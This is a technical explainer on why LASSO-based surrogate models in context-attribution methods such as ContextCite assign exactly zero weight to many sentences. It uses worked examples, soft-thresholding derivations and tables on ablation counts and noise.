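# Why LASSO surrogate models give irrelevant sentences zero weight, and what that does to explanations

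## What does a surrogate model measure when it explains an answer?

A surrogate model is a simple model that researchers fit to the behaviour of a complicated one in order to explain it. To explain an AI system this way, they usually remove parts of the input, run the system again, record how much the output changed, and repeat this with other parts removed. They then fit a linear equation to these records, and its coefficient for each part of the input serves as that part's score. Many methods fit the equation with LASSO, a kind of linear regression that penalises the size of the coefficients and sets some of them to exactly zero. On a long document, LASSO sets most of them to zero, so only a short list of sentences appears to matter.

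Suppose a user gives a language model an article and a question, and wants to know which sentences of the article led to the model's answer. *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) names this problem context attribution and introduces a method for it, ContextCite. In the paper's worked example, Llama-3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, answers a question about the weather in Antarctica in January using the Wikipedia article on the continent's climate. The answer gives January temperatures of −26 °C to −3 °C at McMurdo Station, on the coast, and then temperatures around 15 °C along the Antarctic Peninsula. ContextCite traces this answer mainly to two of the article's 98 sentences.

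### From 98 sentences to 98 scores

ContextCite first splits the article into sources, which are the units it can keep or remove. Here each source is a sentence, but words, paragraphs or whole documents would also work. ContextCite then draws a random mask, a list of 98 ones and zeros where one means keep and zero means remove. A fair coin toss decides each entry, so a typical mask keeps about half of the article. For the Antarctica answer, Cohen-Wang and colleagues drew 32 of the 2^98 (roughly 3 × 10^29) possible masks.

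Each mask leads to one ablation, a run of the model on what remains of the article. ContextCite deletes the missing sentences and joins up the rest, which can change the meaning of the sentences that remain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a text in which John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. If the sentence about Charlie is deleted, "he" refers to John. The ablation then measures the combined effect of losing one sentence and changing the meaning of its neighbours. Other implementations leave the text in place. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces influences through the conversations of AI agents, blocks the model's attention to a source, so the passage under study keeps its position in every ablation.

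The model does not write a new answer during an ablation. ContextCite takes the original answer and computes how probable it still is, given the shortened article. Write C for the article (the "context"), Q for the question, R for the original answer and v for the mask. The quantity is then

$$f(v) = p_{\text{LM}}(R \mid \text{Ablate}(C, v), Q).$$

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. A user can also pick out a single statement from the answer, and f(v) is then the probability of that statement given the shortened article and the part of the answer before the statement. Suppose an answer gives a man's birth year as 1990 and then his age as 34. The age follows from the earlier words of the answer, so shortening the article may not change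 the probability of the age, even though the birth year came from the article.

Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and a linear equation does not respect such limits. Add up enough coefficients and it predicts a probability of 1.3. ContextCite therefore converts each probability to its logit, the logarithm of the odds, which can take any value from minus to plus infinity:

$$g(v) = \log \frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)}.$$

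The surrogate is a linear equation that predicts this logit from the mask:

$$\hat g(v) = b + w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_{98} v_{98}.$$

The intercept b is the prediction when every sentence is removed, and w₁ to w₉₈ are the weights, which ContextCite reports as attribution scores. Thirty-two ablations cannot determine 98 weights, because infinitely many sets of weights fit the 32 results exactly. LASSO narrows the choice by adding a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values. Cohen-Wang and colleagues set the penalty strength to 0.01 in all their experiments.

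A surrogate of this kind covers one answer to one question about one document. Each new answer needs new ablations and a new fit, which *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) aims to avoid with a different method. With 32 ablations, an explanation takes about 32 times as much computation as the answer did, although the ablations can run in parallel and can be reused for every statement in the answer.

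### Reading a weight

A weight of 2 means that keeping the source raises the predicted log-odds of the answer by 2, which multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. The effect on the probability depends on its starting value. An answer at 10% rises to about 45%, one at 50% to about 88%, and one at 99% to just under 99.9%.

The Antarctica weights are far larger. The sentence about temperatures on the Antarctic Peninsula has the highest, 58.1, followed by the sentence about monthly means at McMurdo Station with 33.9 and one about the dryness of the continent with 3.06. The fragment "Ice shelves", which looks like a section heading included among the sentences, has −1.71, so the surrogate predicts a slightly more probable answer without it. A weight of 58.1 multiplies the odds by about 10^25. The factor is so large because f(v) is the probability of the exact wording, and without the source the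 model would have to produce the same place names and figures, token by token, from something else.

When Cohen-Wang and colleagues plotted the surrogate's predictions against the actual logits, the ablations fell into four clusters, depending on whether the article still had both dominant sentences, only one, only the other, or neither. If we ignore the small weights, the clusters should lie at 0, 33.9, 58.1 and 92.0 relative to the case with neither sentence, based on the printed weights. The actual effect of removing both sentences was close to the sum of their separate effects, so a linear equation describes the model well here.

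Effects need not add up so neatly, but the weights have a definite meaning even when they don't. Because the coin tosses are independent, a fit with unlimited ablations and no penalty would give

$$w_i = \mathbb{E}[\,g(v) \mid v_i = 1\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,g(v) \mid v_i = 0\,],$$

the average logit over masks that keep source i, minus the average over masks that remove it. A surrogate weight is an estimate of this difference, distorted somewhat by the penalty and by the small number of ablations. It measures how much a sentence adds, on average, to an article that has lost about half of its other sentences.

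A sentence's score can differ from its leave-one-out effect, which is how much removing that sentence alone from the complete article would hurt the answer. Many people would expect the score to mean the leave-one-out effect, but measuring that directly takes one run of the model for every source. The two quantities are equal when effects add, as they nearly do in the Antarctica case. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes ContextCite's surrogate as an approximation to leave-one-out scores, which seems too generous in general because the two can differ when sentences repeat or depend on one another.

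In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) aim to estimate leave-one-out effects. They object that surrogates have no formal guarantee of accuracy for modern models and can fail when pieces of the context interact nonlinearly. The objection is fair, but their own algorithm's guarantee holds only under an assumption about how smoothly the model's output responds to partial removal of context, and their experiments used a model with one billion parameters.

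### Causing an answer and supporting it

The McMurdo sentence has one of the two dominant weights, but the answer misstates it. The article gives monthly means of −26 °C in August and −3 °C in January. Llama-3-8B turned these two ends of the yearly range into a range for January alone, a claim that the sentence caused but does not support.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish contributive attribution, which finds the sources that cause a model to generate a statement, from corroborative attribution, which finds the sources that support or imply it. ContextCite is a contributive method. Nothing in the article supports the McMurdo claim, so a search for corroboration might return no sources, but ContextCite identifies the sentence that the model misread.

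A sentence can also support an answer while having little effect on whether the model gives it. In another of the paper's examples, Llama-3-8B was asked which party the Australian politician Robert Askin represented, and it correctly answered the Liberal Party. The article's opening sentence directly supports this answer by describing Askin as the first premier of New South Wales from that party, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues report a weight of only 0.0391 for it. By that estimate, the sentence raises the odds of the answer by 4%. The model may have been able to name the party from its training or from other sentences in the article, but the weight alone does not show which.

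*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) examines this ambiguity. Its example is a passage of software documentation that correctly explains that a certain command works in version 1 of the Python library pandas. If the model could have produced this fact without the passage, removing it changes little, and the passage's score falls towards zero, as an irrelevant passage's would.

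Some evidence suggests that models tend to use the document even when they could answer from memory. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026), a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal states) attributed 87.1% of answers to the context in cases where context and memory were each sufficient. Removing a sentence may still fail to reveal that the model used it. The model may take its answer from the sentence when it is there and from memory when it is gone, in which case the ablation will show almost no change.

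A weight of zero is therefore evidence only that the answer would have been about as probable without the sentence. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the surrogate fits. The sentence may still be on topic and useful to someone checking the answer.

### Two measures of faithfulness

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it predicts what the model does when sources go missing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure this in two ways. The top-k log-probability drop removes the k sources with the highest scores, all at once, and records how far the log-probability of the original answer falls:

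$$\text{Top-}k\text{-drop} = \log p_{\text{LM}}(R \mid C, Q) - \log p_{\text{LM}}(R \mid \text{Ablate}(C, v_{\text{top-}k}), Q).$$

Here v_top-k is the mask that removes those k sources and keeps everything else. If removing one method's top k sources produces a larger drop than removing another's, the first method has found sentences with more influence on the answer. For k = 1, a leave-one-out method always achieves the best possible result because it tests the removal of each source in turn. The measure does not depend on the weights of sources below the cut. With k = 2 in the Antarctica case, the other 96 weights could take any lower values, including wrong zeros, without changing the result.

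The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, involves all the weights. Park and colleagues introduced it in 2023 for tracing a model's predictions to its training examples. One draws m fresh random masks, adds up the weights of the sources that each mask keeps, and compares the order of these sums with the order of the probabilities that the model actually assigns to the answer:

$$\text{LDS} = \rho\big(\{f(v_1), \dots, f(v_m)\},\ \{\langle w, v_1\rangle, \dots, \langle w, v_m\rangle\}\big).$$

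The angle brackets denote the sum of the kept weights, and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. Only ranks count, so it doesn't matter that the surrogate predicts logits while f(v) is a probability. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that users hold back a few ablations from the fit and compute the LDS on them before trusting an explanation.

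Readers can't tell from high marks on either measure whether a low-scoring sentence supports the answer. As Trinh and colleagues point out, both measures work by removal, so a sentence whose content the model can supply itself looks unimportant in both the method and the test.

### A line of sparse surrogates

Most of ContextCite's 2024 design came from earlier work. LIME (2016) explained classifiers' predictions by masking input features and fitting a LASSO surrogate, giving more weight to ablations closer to the original input. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, changed the weighting so that the surrogate's coefficients estimate Shapley values, a game-theoretic way of dividing credit. Ilyas and colleagues applied the idea to training data in datamodels (2022), where a mask removes training examples and the surrogate predicts the trained model's output on a test case.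 ContextCite masks sentences to explain generated text and weights every ablation equally. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe it as roughly an extension of LIME, and they kept LIME's sparsity.

In the Askin answer, the opening sentence has a weight of 0.0391, the next highest weight is 0.0127, for a passage about freeways and slum clearance, and the third and fourth highest are zero. *Tokengeist* reports similar sparsity for agent conversations, where a median of 77 sentences and 64 ablations yield only a small set of non-zero weights. Yet deleting almost any sentence from a prompt changes the probability of an answer at least slightly, and ordinary regression without a penalty would give practically every sentence some weight. LASSO can instead give a sentence a weight of exactly zero even when deleting it has a small effect on the model's response.

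## Why does LASSO give some sentences a weight of exactly zero?

LASSO picks the weights that minimise the sum of two terms, the surrogate's squared error on the ablations and a penalty on the size of the weights. The statistician Robert Tibshirani introduced it in 1996, and the name is short for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator". ContextCite uses a standard Python implementation, scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear_model.Lasso*, which minimises

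$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(y_j - b - \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_{ji}\Big)^2 + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|.$$

Here n is the number of ablations, d is the number of sources, y_j is the logit from ablation j, and v_ji is the entry for source i in that ablation's mask. The penalty does not apply to the intercept b. When α = 0, the penalty disappears and the problem becomes ordinary least squares (OLS), which has its own function in scikit-learn.

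Some textbooks leave out the division by 2n. Their penalty strength must be 2nα to give the same weights, which is 0.64 for ContextCite's α of 0.01 and 32 ablations.

### The cost of a small weight

Suppose that a sentence's weight is currently zero. Raising it to a small positive number ε changes the surrogate's predictions for every ablation that kept the sentence, and this lowers the error term by about c_i ε, where

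$$c_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(v_{ji} - \bar v_i)\, r_j.$$

Each r_j is a residual, the actual logit minus the surrogate's prediction, and v̄_i is the share of ablations that kept the sentence. So c_i is the covariance between the residuals and the sentence's mask column, the list of ones and zeros showing which ablations kept it. c_i is positive if, when the sentence is present, the answer tends to be more probable than the surrogate predicts.

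The same change raises the penalty by αε. If c_i is smaller than α, the change costs more than it saves. A small negative weight costs just as much, and it saves something only if c_i is negative. The weight therefore stays at zero when

$$|c_i| \le \alpha.$$

Larger changes to the weight do no better. The error term is a bowl-shaped function of the weight, so each further step away from zero reduces the error by less than the last, while the penalty rises by the same amount each time. If a sentence has a non-zero weight, LASSO increases the size of that weight until the next step would reduce the error only as much as it raises the penalty. At that point, the covariance between the sentence's mask column and the remaining residuals has an absolute value of exactly α.

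The condition uses the residuals because an irrelevant sentence can covary with the raw logits by chance. With 32 random masks, the columns of two sentences typically have a chance correlation of about 0.18, positive or negative. Suppose an irrelevant sentence in the Antarctica article has a column whose correlation with that of the Antarctic Peninsula sentence is 0.18. The Peninsula sentence has a weight of 58.1, so this correlation alone gives the irrelevant sentence a covariance with the raw logits of about 58.1 × 0.18 × ¼, or 2.6, which is 260 times ContextCite's α. Once the surrogate has given the Peninsula sentence its weight, almost all of that covariance disappears from the residuals, and the irrelevant sentence can stay at zero.

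Scikit-learn finds the solution by coordinate descent, which means that it adjusts one weight at a time and cycles through them until they stop changing. If the other weights stay fixed, and c_i now stands for the covariance with the residuals of a surrogate that leaves source i out, the best value is

$$w_i = \frac{\operatorname{sign}(c_i)\,\max(|c_i| - \alpha,\ 0)}{s_i^2},$$

where s_i² is the variance of the mask column. When |c_i| is at most α, the formula returns 0. The zeros in a LASSO explanation are therefore exact, and nobody has to round small numbers to get them.

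### Why ridge regression has no zeros

Ridge regression uses a penalty on the squares of the weights. In the same convention as above, it replaces the second term with (α/2) · Σ w_i², and the best value for a single weight becomes

$$w_i = \frac{c_i}{s_i^2 + \alpha}.$$

A ridge weight is zero only if the covariance is exactly zero, which practically never happens with measured logits, because a squared penalty is tiny for a very small weight. With α = 0.05, the penalty on a weight of 0.01 is 0.0005 under LASSO and 0.0000025 under ridge. The ridge penalty per unit of weight falls towards zero as the weight does, so any reduction in squared error, however slight, is enough to move the weight off zero.

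Textbooks usually explain this with a picture. Minimizing the squared error under a fixed limit on the size of the weights leads to the same solutions as adding a penalty. With two sentences, each pair of weights is a point on a plane, with w₁ on the horizontal axis and w₂ on the vertical axis. The points within the LASSO limit, |w₁| + |w₂| ≤ t, form a diamond with its corners on the axes, and those within the ridge limit, w₁² + w₂² ≤ t², form a disc.

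Suppose OLS gives the two sentences weights of 2.10 and 0.15. If the mask columns are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the squared error grows with the distance from the point (2.10, 0.15), so the solution is the point of the diamond or disc nearest to it. For a diamond with t = 1.90, the nearest point is the corner (1.90, 0), where the second weight is zero. The nearest point of a disc lies on the line from its centre to the OLS point, so both weights shrink by the same proportion and neither reaches zero. When mask columns are correlated, the curves of equal squared error are tilted ellipses, but they still often touch the diamond first at a corner. With 98 sentences, the diamond becomes a 98-dimensional shape, and most of the weights are zero at its corners and along its edges.

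### Soft thresholding in a six-sentence document

The weights are easiest to calculate when the masks are balanced and uncorrelated. A document with six sentences has only 64 possible masks, and if we run all of them, each sentence is present in exactly half and each pair of sentences is present together in exactly a quarter. Every mask column then has variance ½ × ½ = ¼ and no correlation with any other. Write ŵ_i for the OLS weight. Apart from a constant that no choice of weights can change, the objective splits into a separate problem for each sentence:

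$$\tfrac{1}{8}(w_i - \hat w_i)^2 + \alpha |w_i|.$$

For a positive weight, setting the derivative to zero gives ¼(w_i − ŵ_i) + α = 0, so w_i = ŵ_i − 4α. If 4α is larger than ŵ_i, this would make the weight negative, and the minimum is at zero instead. Negative weights work the same way in the other direction. Altogether,

$$w_i = \operatorname{sign}(\hat w_i)\,\max(|\hat w_i| - 4\alpha,\ 0).$$

Statisticians call this soft thresholding. It moves every OLS weight towards zero by 4α, and weights smaller than 4α in magnitude become zero. With α = 0.05, the threshold is 0.20.

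| Sentence | OLS | Ridge, α = 0.05 | LASSO, α = 0.05 | LASSO, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.10 | 1.75 | 1.90 | 2.06 |
| B | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.11 |
| D | −0.08 | −0.067 | 0 | −0.04 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.042 | 0 | 0.01 |
| F | −0.02 | −0.017 | 0 | 0 |

For sentence C, the first small step away from zero lowers the error term by ¼ × 0.15 = 0.0375 per unit of weight but raises the penalty by 0.05, so LASSO leaves the weight at zero, even though C raises the log-odds of the answer by 0.15 on average across the 64 runs. For sentence A, the first step lowers the error term by 0.525 per unit, so LASSO increases the weight until that reduction falls to 0.05, which happens at a weight of 1.90.

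LASSO also makes the nonzero weights too small. Sentence A loses about 10% of its OLS weight and sentence B about 17%, so A looks 1.9 times as influential as B when the OLS ratio is 1.75. Ridge keeps the ratio at 1.75, because here it multiplies all six weights by the same factor. LASSO also pulls the surrogate's predictions towards the average logit. The six OLS weights add up to 3.40 and the LASSO weights to 2.90. Since the intercept adjusts to keep the average prediction correct, the prediction for the complete document falls by 0.25 log-odds. To undo the shrinkage, some analysts run a second regression, called a refit, that includes only the sentences with nonzero weights and has no penalty.

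MathWorks's MATLAB documentation gives a simulated example with 100 observations of five variables. The true weights are 0, 2, 0, −3 and 0, and the data include a little noise. At one penalty strength, LASSO returns 0, 1.6093, 0, −2.5865 and 0. It gives nonzero weights to the right two variables, but those weights are too close to zero by 0.39 and 0.41. These amounts are nearly equal even though one true weight is 1.5 times the size of the other. Soft thresholding predicts this for variables with about the same variance.

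As we lower α from a large value, the weights become nonzero one after another. In the six-sentence document, every weight is zero when α is at least 0.525, the largest covariance between a mask column and the logits. Sentence A gets a nonzero weight once α falls below 0.525, B below 0.30, C below 0.0375, D below 0.02, E below 0.0125 and F below 0.005. A program that searches for a suitable penalty can start at the smallest α that makes every weight zero. StochasticForceInference's *Source code for SFI.inference.sparse.lasso* starts there and works down to a ten-thousandth of that value.

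Between the points where variables enter the model, the weights change linearly, even when the mask columns are correlated. In 2004, Bradley Efron and colleagues published an efficient algorithm that computes the whole path. An example in scikit-learn's source code (copy hosted on GitVerse) has five variables with true weights of 0, 0, 0, 97.9 and 45.7. The fourth weight grows from zero to 46.96 before the fifth begins to change, and the path ends at 97.99 and 45.70, with the other three still at zero. An analyst who stopped before the fifth weight changed would have concluded that only the fourth variable mattered.

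### The threshold depends on the units

The effect of ContextCite's α of 0.01 depends on the units of the masks and the output. Suppose the fit uses raw masks of ones and zeros and the logit of the whole answer. If the masks are balanced and uncorrelated, a sentence gets a non-zero weight only if it changes the log-odds by more than 0.04, which changes the odds by about 4%. If the surrogate predicted the probability instead, the same α would give a threshold of 4 percentage points.

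Many analysts standardise their variables before a LASSO fit by subtracting each column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A balanced mask column has a standard deviation of ½, so its weight after standardising is half the raw weight. The standardised column has variance 1, so LASSO sets this halved weight to zero when its magnitude is below α. In raw units, the threshold is 2α, or 0.02 log-odds.

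Older versions of scikit-learn had a `normalize` option that subtracted each column's mean and then divided the column by its length as a vector (the square root of the sum of its squares). This length grows with the number of ablations. For balanced masks, the threshold in raw units becomes 2α√n, which is 0.11 log-odds with 32 ablations and 0.32 with 256. The developers deprecated the option in version 1.0 and told users to standardise the columns in a separate step, so the same settings can give different sentences zero weight depending on the scikit-learn version the code was written for.

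The threshold also depends on the share of sentences that each mask keeps. If each ablation kept 90% of the sentences instead of half, the variance of a column would be 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the threshold on raw masks would rise from 4α to about 11α. Even when fair coin tosses decide which sentences to keep, 32 masks rarely keep every sentence exactly 16 times. A sentence kept in only 10 of them has a variance of 0.215 and a threshold of 0.047, so it needs a slightly larger effect to get a nonzero weight than a sentence kept in 16.

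Dividing the output by the length of the answer makes the biggest difference. Long answers have very low probabilities and so large negative logits, and an implementation might divide each logit by the number of tokens to put answers of different lengths on a similar scale. For a 50-token answer, this makes every OLS weight 50 times smaller but leaves α unchanged. The threshold in the original units is then 50 × 0.04 = 2 log-odds on raw masks, or 1 on standardised ones. With a threshold of 2, a sentence could multiply the odds of the answer by seven and still get a weight of zero.

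The algorithm in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' paper fits LASSO to the raw masks and undivided logits, which implies the 0.04 threshold. But their description of the software package doesn't mention scaling, and an implementation may differ from the printed algorithm, so interpreting a particular zero requires checking the code that performs the fit.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues count a source as relevant to a statement if removing it alone changes the statement's probability by a factor of at least two, which is 0.69 on the log scale. A threshold of 0.04 is far lower, so under the printed algorithm the penalty itself should remove only sentences with much weaker effects. If the code divided the logits by the number of tokens, the threshold on raw masks would exceed 0.69 for statements of 18 tokens or more, and the penalty could remove sentences that meet their definition of relevant.

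The units also affect how we read small nonzero weights. The opening sentence of the Askin article has a weight of 0.0391. If the 0.04 threshold applies, LASSO has reduced this weight by about 0.04, and the OLS weight would be near 0.08, twice as large. This estimate is rough because the masks in that fit had some correlation. The same reduction makes no practical difference for the Antarctic Peninsula sentence.

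### Too few ablations for the number of sentences

When there are fewer ablations than sentences, some weights would be zero even with a very small penalty. This is because LASSO always has a solution with no more non-zero weights than ablations, or one fewer if the model has an intercept. With 32 ablations, 98 sentences and an intercept, such a solution has at most 31 non-zero weights, so at least 67 sentences get zero weight regardless of their effects.

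The proof takes a few steps. Because the surrogate has an intercept, we can subtract the mean from each mask column without changing the fit. Each column is then a list of 32 numbers that add up to zero, and at most 31 such lists can be linearly independent. Suppose a LASSO solution has more than 31 non-zero weights. Then some combination of the corresponding columns, with coefficients δ_i that are not all zero, cancels out:

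$$\sum_i \delta_i\,(v_{ji} - \bar v_i) = 0 \quad \text{for every ablation } j.$$

We can change each weight from w_i to w_i + tδ_i. Because the combination cancels, the predictions and the squared error stay the same once the intercept is adjusted. As t moves away from zero, the sum of the absolute weights changes linearly, at least until one of the weights reaches zero. If the slope were not zero, moving t in one direction would lower the penalty without changing the squared error, so the original weights would not have been a solution. The sum must therefore stay constant, and we can move t until one of the weights reaches zero, which gives another solution with one fewer non-zero weight. Repeating this leaves at most 31 non-zero weights.

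This argument proves that one such solution exists, but other equally good solutions may have more non-zero weights. If every mask either kept or removed two sentences together, a combined weight of 1 could go entirely to one of them or be split equally between them, with the same error and penalty. For a given pair and 32 random masks, the chance of this is about one in four billion. Less obvious dependencies among columns can also cause ties. In 2013, Ryan Tibshirani gave conditions under which the solution is unique. They hold with probability one when the columns come from a continuous distribution, but that guarantee doesn't cover columns of ones and zeros.

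The limit matters more for longer documents. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report the number of sentences in samples of up to 1,000 examples from five datasets. CNN DailyMail contains news articles to summarise, and the other four contain questions with passages or articles that help to answer them. Subtracting 31 from the number of sentences, or 255 for a fit with 256 ablations, gives the number of unavoidable zeros below.

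| Dataset | Sentences, average document | Zeros with 32 ablations | Sentences, longest document | Zeros with 32 ablations | Zeros with 256 ablations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN DailyMail | 32.4 | 1 | 172 | 141 | 0 |
| MS MARCO | 36.0 | 5 | 95 | 64 | 0 |
| Hotpot QA | 42.0 | 11 | 94 | 63 | 0 |
| Natural Questions | 103.3 | 72 | 353 | 322 | 98 |
| TyDi QA | 165.8 | 135 | 872 | 841 | 617 |

For a typical news article, nearly all the zeros must come from the penalty rather than the limit. For a TyDi QA article of average length, the limit alone forces about four fifths of the sentences to have zero weight. Dividing the text into smaller sources raises that share. In their 2025 paper, Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the same kind of surrogate and LASSO settings to individual tokens as well as sentences. Even with 256 ablations, the most they used, at least 745 tokens in a 1,000-token article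 would have zero weight.

The justification given for fitting LASSO with fewer ablations than sources is that a model often relies on only a few of its sources when it generates a passage. If that is true of a particular answer, the 31 non-zero weights that 32 ablations allow are more than enough. But LASSO returns a short list even when the answer depends on many sources. If each of the 98 sentences in an article raised the log-odds of the answer by exactly 1, a fit with 32 ablations would still have a solution with at least 67 zeros, and the random masks would determine which sentences got them. Lowering α would not help, since the proof works for any positive penalty. With 99 or more ablations, the limit no longer forces any of the 98 weights to zero, and any remaining zeros come from the penalty.

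## How do the zeros change signal and noise?

If we run a language model twice on the same shortened article, it assigns the original answer the same probability both times, apart from tiny numerical differences. The random word choice that makes chatbots vary their replies doesn't affect this probability, because an ablation scores a fixed answer. Liaw and colleagues therefore treat the quantity they measure as a deterministic function of the context. Two explanations of the same answer can still differ because they use different masks, and a sentence with no effect can receive a nonzero weight by chance. The LASSO penalty removes this noise by setting such weights to zero, but it also removes small real effects.

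### Where the noise comes from

We can split the model's response to a mask into a linear part and a remainder:

$$g(v) = b + w_1 v_1 + \dots + w_d v_d + m(v).$$

The w_i are now the true weights, the average effects that an unpenalised fit would find with unlimited ablations. The remainder m(v), or misfit, is the part of the response that no linear surrogate can express. It arises when sentences' effects aren't additive, for example because two sentences state the same fact. Over all possible masks, the misfit averages zero and is uncorrelated with any sentence's mask column. Its standard deviation, in log-odds, is σ.

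In a small sample of masks, the misfit does correlate with the columns. Suppose that 16 of 32 masks keep an irrelevant sentence and 16 remove it. The two groups' average misfits will differ somewhat, and the difference has a standard deviation of σ√(1/16 + 1/16), or about 0.35σ. A regression can't distinguish this difference from an effect of the sentence. For n masks, the standard deviation is 2σ/√n, which is the sampling error of a weight. Running the same 32 masks again would give the same error, but 32 new masks would give a different one.

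Without misfit, OLS could recover all 98 weights exactly from any 99 suitable ablations. With fewer than 99, many fits are possible even without misfit, and the choice of masks determines which one LASSO's penalty favours.

*The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) also separates misfit from randomness in the model or the computer system, such as limited numerical precision, but then combines both into a single Gaussian noise term. This simplifies the mathematics, but misfit depends on which sentences are present, and more ablations don't remove it.

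*ProxySPEX* (2025) compares LASSO with a surrogate that can also represent interactions between parts of the input. The number of masks ranged from 2 to 8 times d·log₂ d, or about 1,300 to 5,200 for an article with d = 98 sentences. As the number of masks grew, LASSO's accuracy on fresh masks levelled off while the interaction model's kept improving, so much of LASSO's remaining error was probably misfit.

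### Three signal-to-noise ratios

A claim that sparsity improves the signal-to-noise ratio could refer to any of three quantities, and LASSO affects them differently.

The model's responses have a ratio of their own, the variance of the linear part divided by the variance of the misfit. When fair coin tosses decide the masks, this is

$$\frac{\tfrac14 \sum_i w_i^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose two sentences have true weights of 2 and 1.25, the other 96 have weights of zero, and σ is 1. The signal-to-noise ratio is then 1.39, so even the best linear surrogate would explain only 58% of the variance in the logits. LASSO can't change this because the model produces the responses before the fit begins, but splitting or masking the text differently might.

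Each weight can also be compared with its own sampling error. With 32 ablations and σ = 1, the sampling error is 0.35, so a weight of 2 is 5.7 times the error, while a weight of 0.15 is less than half of it. This ratio grows in proportion to √n, where n is the number of ablations. LASSO can raise the ratio too, by leaving fewer weights to estimate. For OLS with random masks and d sentences, the sampling error is roughly 2σ/√(n − d − 1), which is 0.60 with 110 ablations and 98 sentences. If LASSO picks the two relevant sentences, a refit on just those two reduces the error to 0.19.

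A third ratio is the share of the displayed attribution (the sum of the absolute weights) that falls on sentences that matter. In the same example with 256 ablations, OLS would give the 96 irrelevant sentences weights of about 0.13 each, positive or negative. Their absolute values add up to about 12, compared with 3.25 for the two relevant sentences, so only about a fifth of the displayed attribution would fall on sentences that matter. If LASSO keeps exactly those two, the share rises to 100%. But the list would look equally clean if LASSO kept only one of them, which would also give a share of 100%, or only one irrelevant sentence, which would give a share of zero.

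### Scoring the six-sentence document

The six-sentence document from the previous section can show how much error the zeros remove. Running all 64 masks gives the true weights directly, so suppose we ran only 16, chosen so that each sentence is present in half of those 16 and each pair in a quarter. The mask columns are still uncorrelated, so soft thresholding works as before. Suppose also that the OLS weights are the same as in the earlier table: 2.10, 1.20, 0.15, −0.08, 0.05 and −0.02. Any difference between these and the true weights comes from misfit in the 16 masks.

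LASSO with α = 0.05 turns the weights into 1.90, 1.00 and four zeros. A refit keeps the four zeros and restores the other two weights to 2.10 and 1.20. The table gives the squared error summed over the six weights for two possible sets of true weights.

| True weights | OLS | LASSO | LASSO with refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1.25, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.0443 | 0.0725 | 0.0125 |
| 2, 1.25, 0.15, 0, 0, 0 | 0.0218 | 0.0950 | 0.0350 |

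In the first row the true weights are sparse, and LASSO correctly sets four weights to zero. This removes 0.0318 of squared error, almost three quarters of the OLS total. LASSO still has a larger total error than OLS because it shrinks the second weight from 1.20 to 1.00, when the true value is 1.25, and that error alone contributes 0.0625. The refit has the smallest error because it keeps the four zeros but does not shrink the other weights.

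Even without a refit, LASSO would have a smaller error than OLS in a longer document with eight or more similar irrelevant sentences. Each of the four here adds about 0.008 to the OLS error, while shrinkage adds 0.06 in total to the LASSO error.

In the second row, the third sentence has a small real effect, and OLS does best. Even the refit now has a larger error than OLS because it leaves out an effect of 0.15. In general, dropping a sentence lowers the expected squared error only if its true weight is smaller than its sampling error. The second row somewhat favors OLS because it assumes that the estimate of 0.15 is exactly right. But both rows are compatible with the same 16 ablations, so an analyst who sees only the data can't tell which one applies.

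These errors also affect predictions. With fair coin tosses and the best intercept, a surrogate's mean squared error on fresh masks is

$$\sigma^2 + \tfrac14 \sum_i (\hat w_i - w_i)^2,$$

where ŵ_i is the fitted weight, with or without a penalty. Better weights reduce only the second term. If σ is large, two surrogates can have quite different weights and almost the same prediction error.

### The smallest effect LASSO can detect

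LASSO gives an irrelevant sentence zero weight only if α is larger than the chance covariance between the sentence's mask column and the residuals. Once the surrogate has accounted for the relevant sentences, the residuals are mostly misfit, and this covariance has a standard deviation of σ/(2√n), which is 0.088 for σ = 1 and n = 32 ablations.

An α of 0.088 would be too small for a long document. About a third of irrelevant sentences have a covariance more than one standard deviation from zero, so roughly 30 of them would get non-zero weights. The largest of d independent normal variables is typically about √(2 ln d) standard deviations from zero, which is 3.03 for 98 sentences. To silence nearly all irrelevant sentences, we therefore need

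$$\alpha \approx \frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt n}\sqrt{2 \ln d}.$$

For 32 ablations this gives α ≈ 0.27. Even then, an irrelevant sentence would slip through in roughly one explanation out of four.

Soft thresholding sets weights below 4α to zero, so the same penalty also removes real effects smaller than about 1.07 log-odds. A sentence could multiply the odds of the answer by 2.9 and still have a weight of zero. The next table shows how this detection limit falls as the number of ablations increases, again for 98 sentences and σ = 1.

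| Ablations | α needed | Smallest detectable weight | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.27 | 1.07 | × 2.9 |
| 64 | 0.19 | 0.76 | × 2.1 |
| 128 | 0.13 | 0.54 | × 1.7 |
| 256 | 0.09 | 0.38 | × 1.5 |

Using eight times as many ablations lowers the limit by a factor of only 2.8. The limit is also proportional to σ, so an answer with half the misfit has half the limit in every row. In the Antarctica case, the McMurdo sentence's weight of 33.9 would stay nonzero with 32 ablations unless σ was more than about 30.

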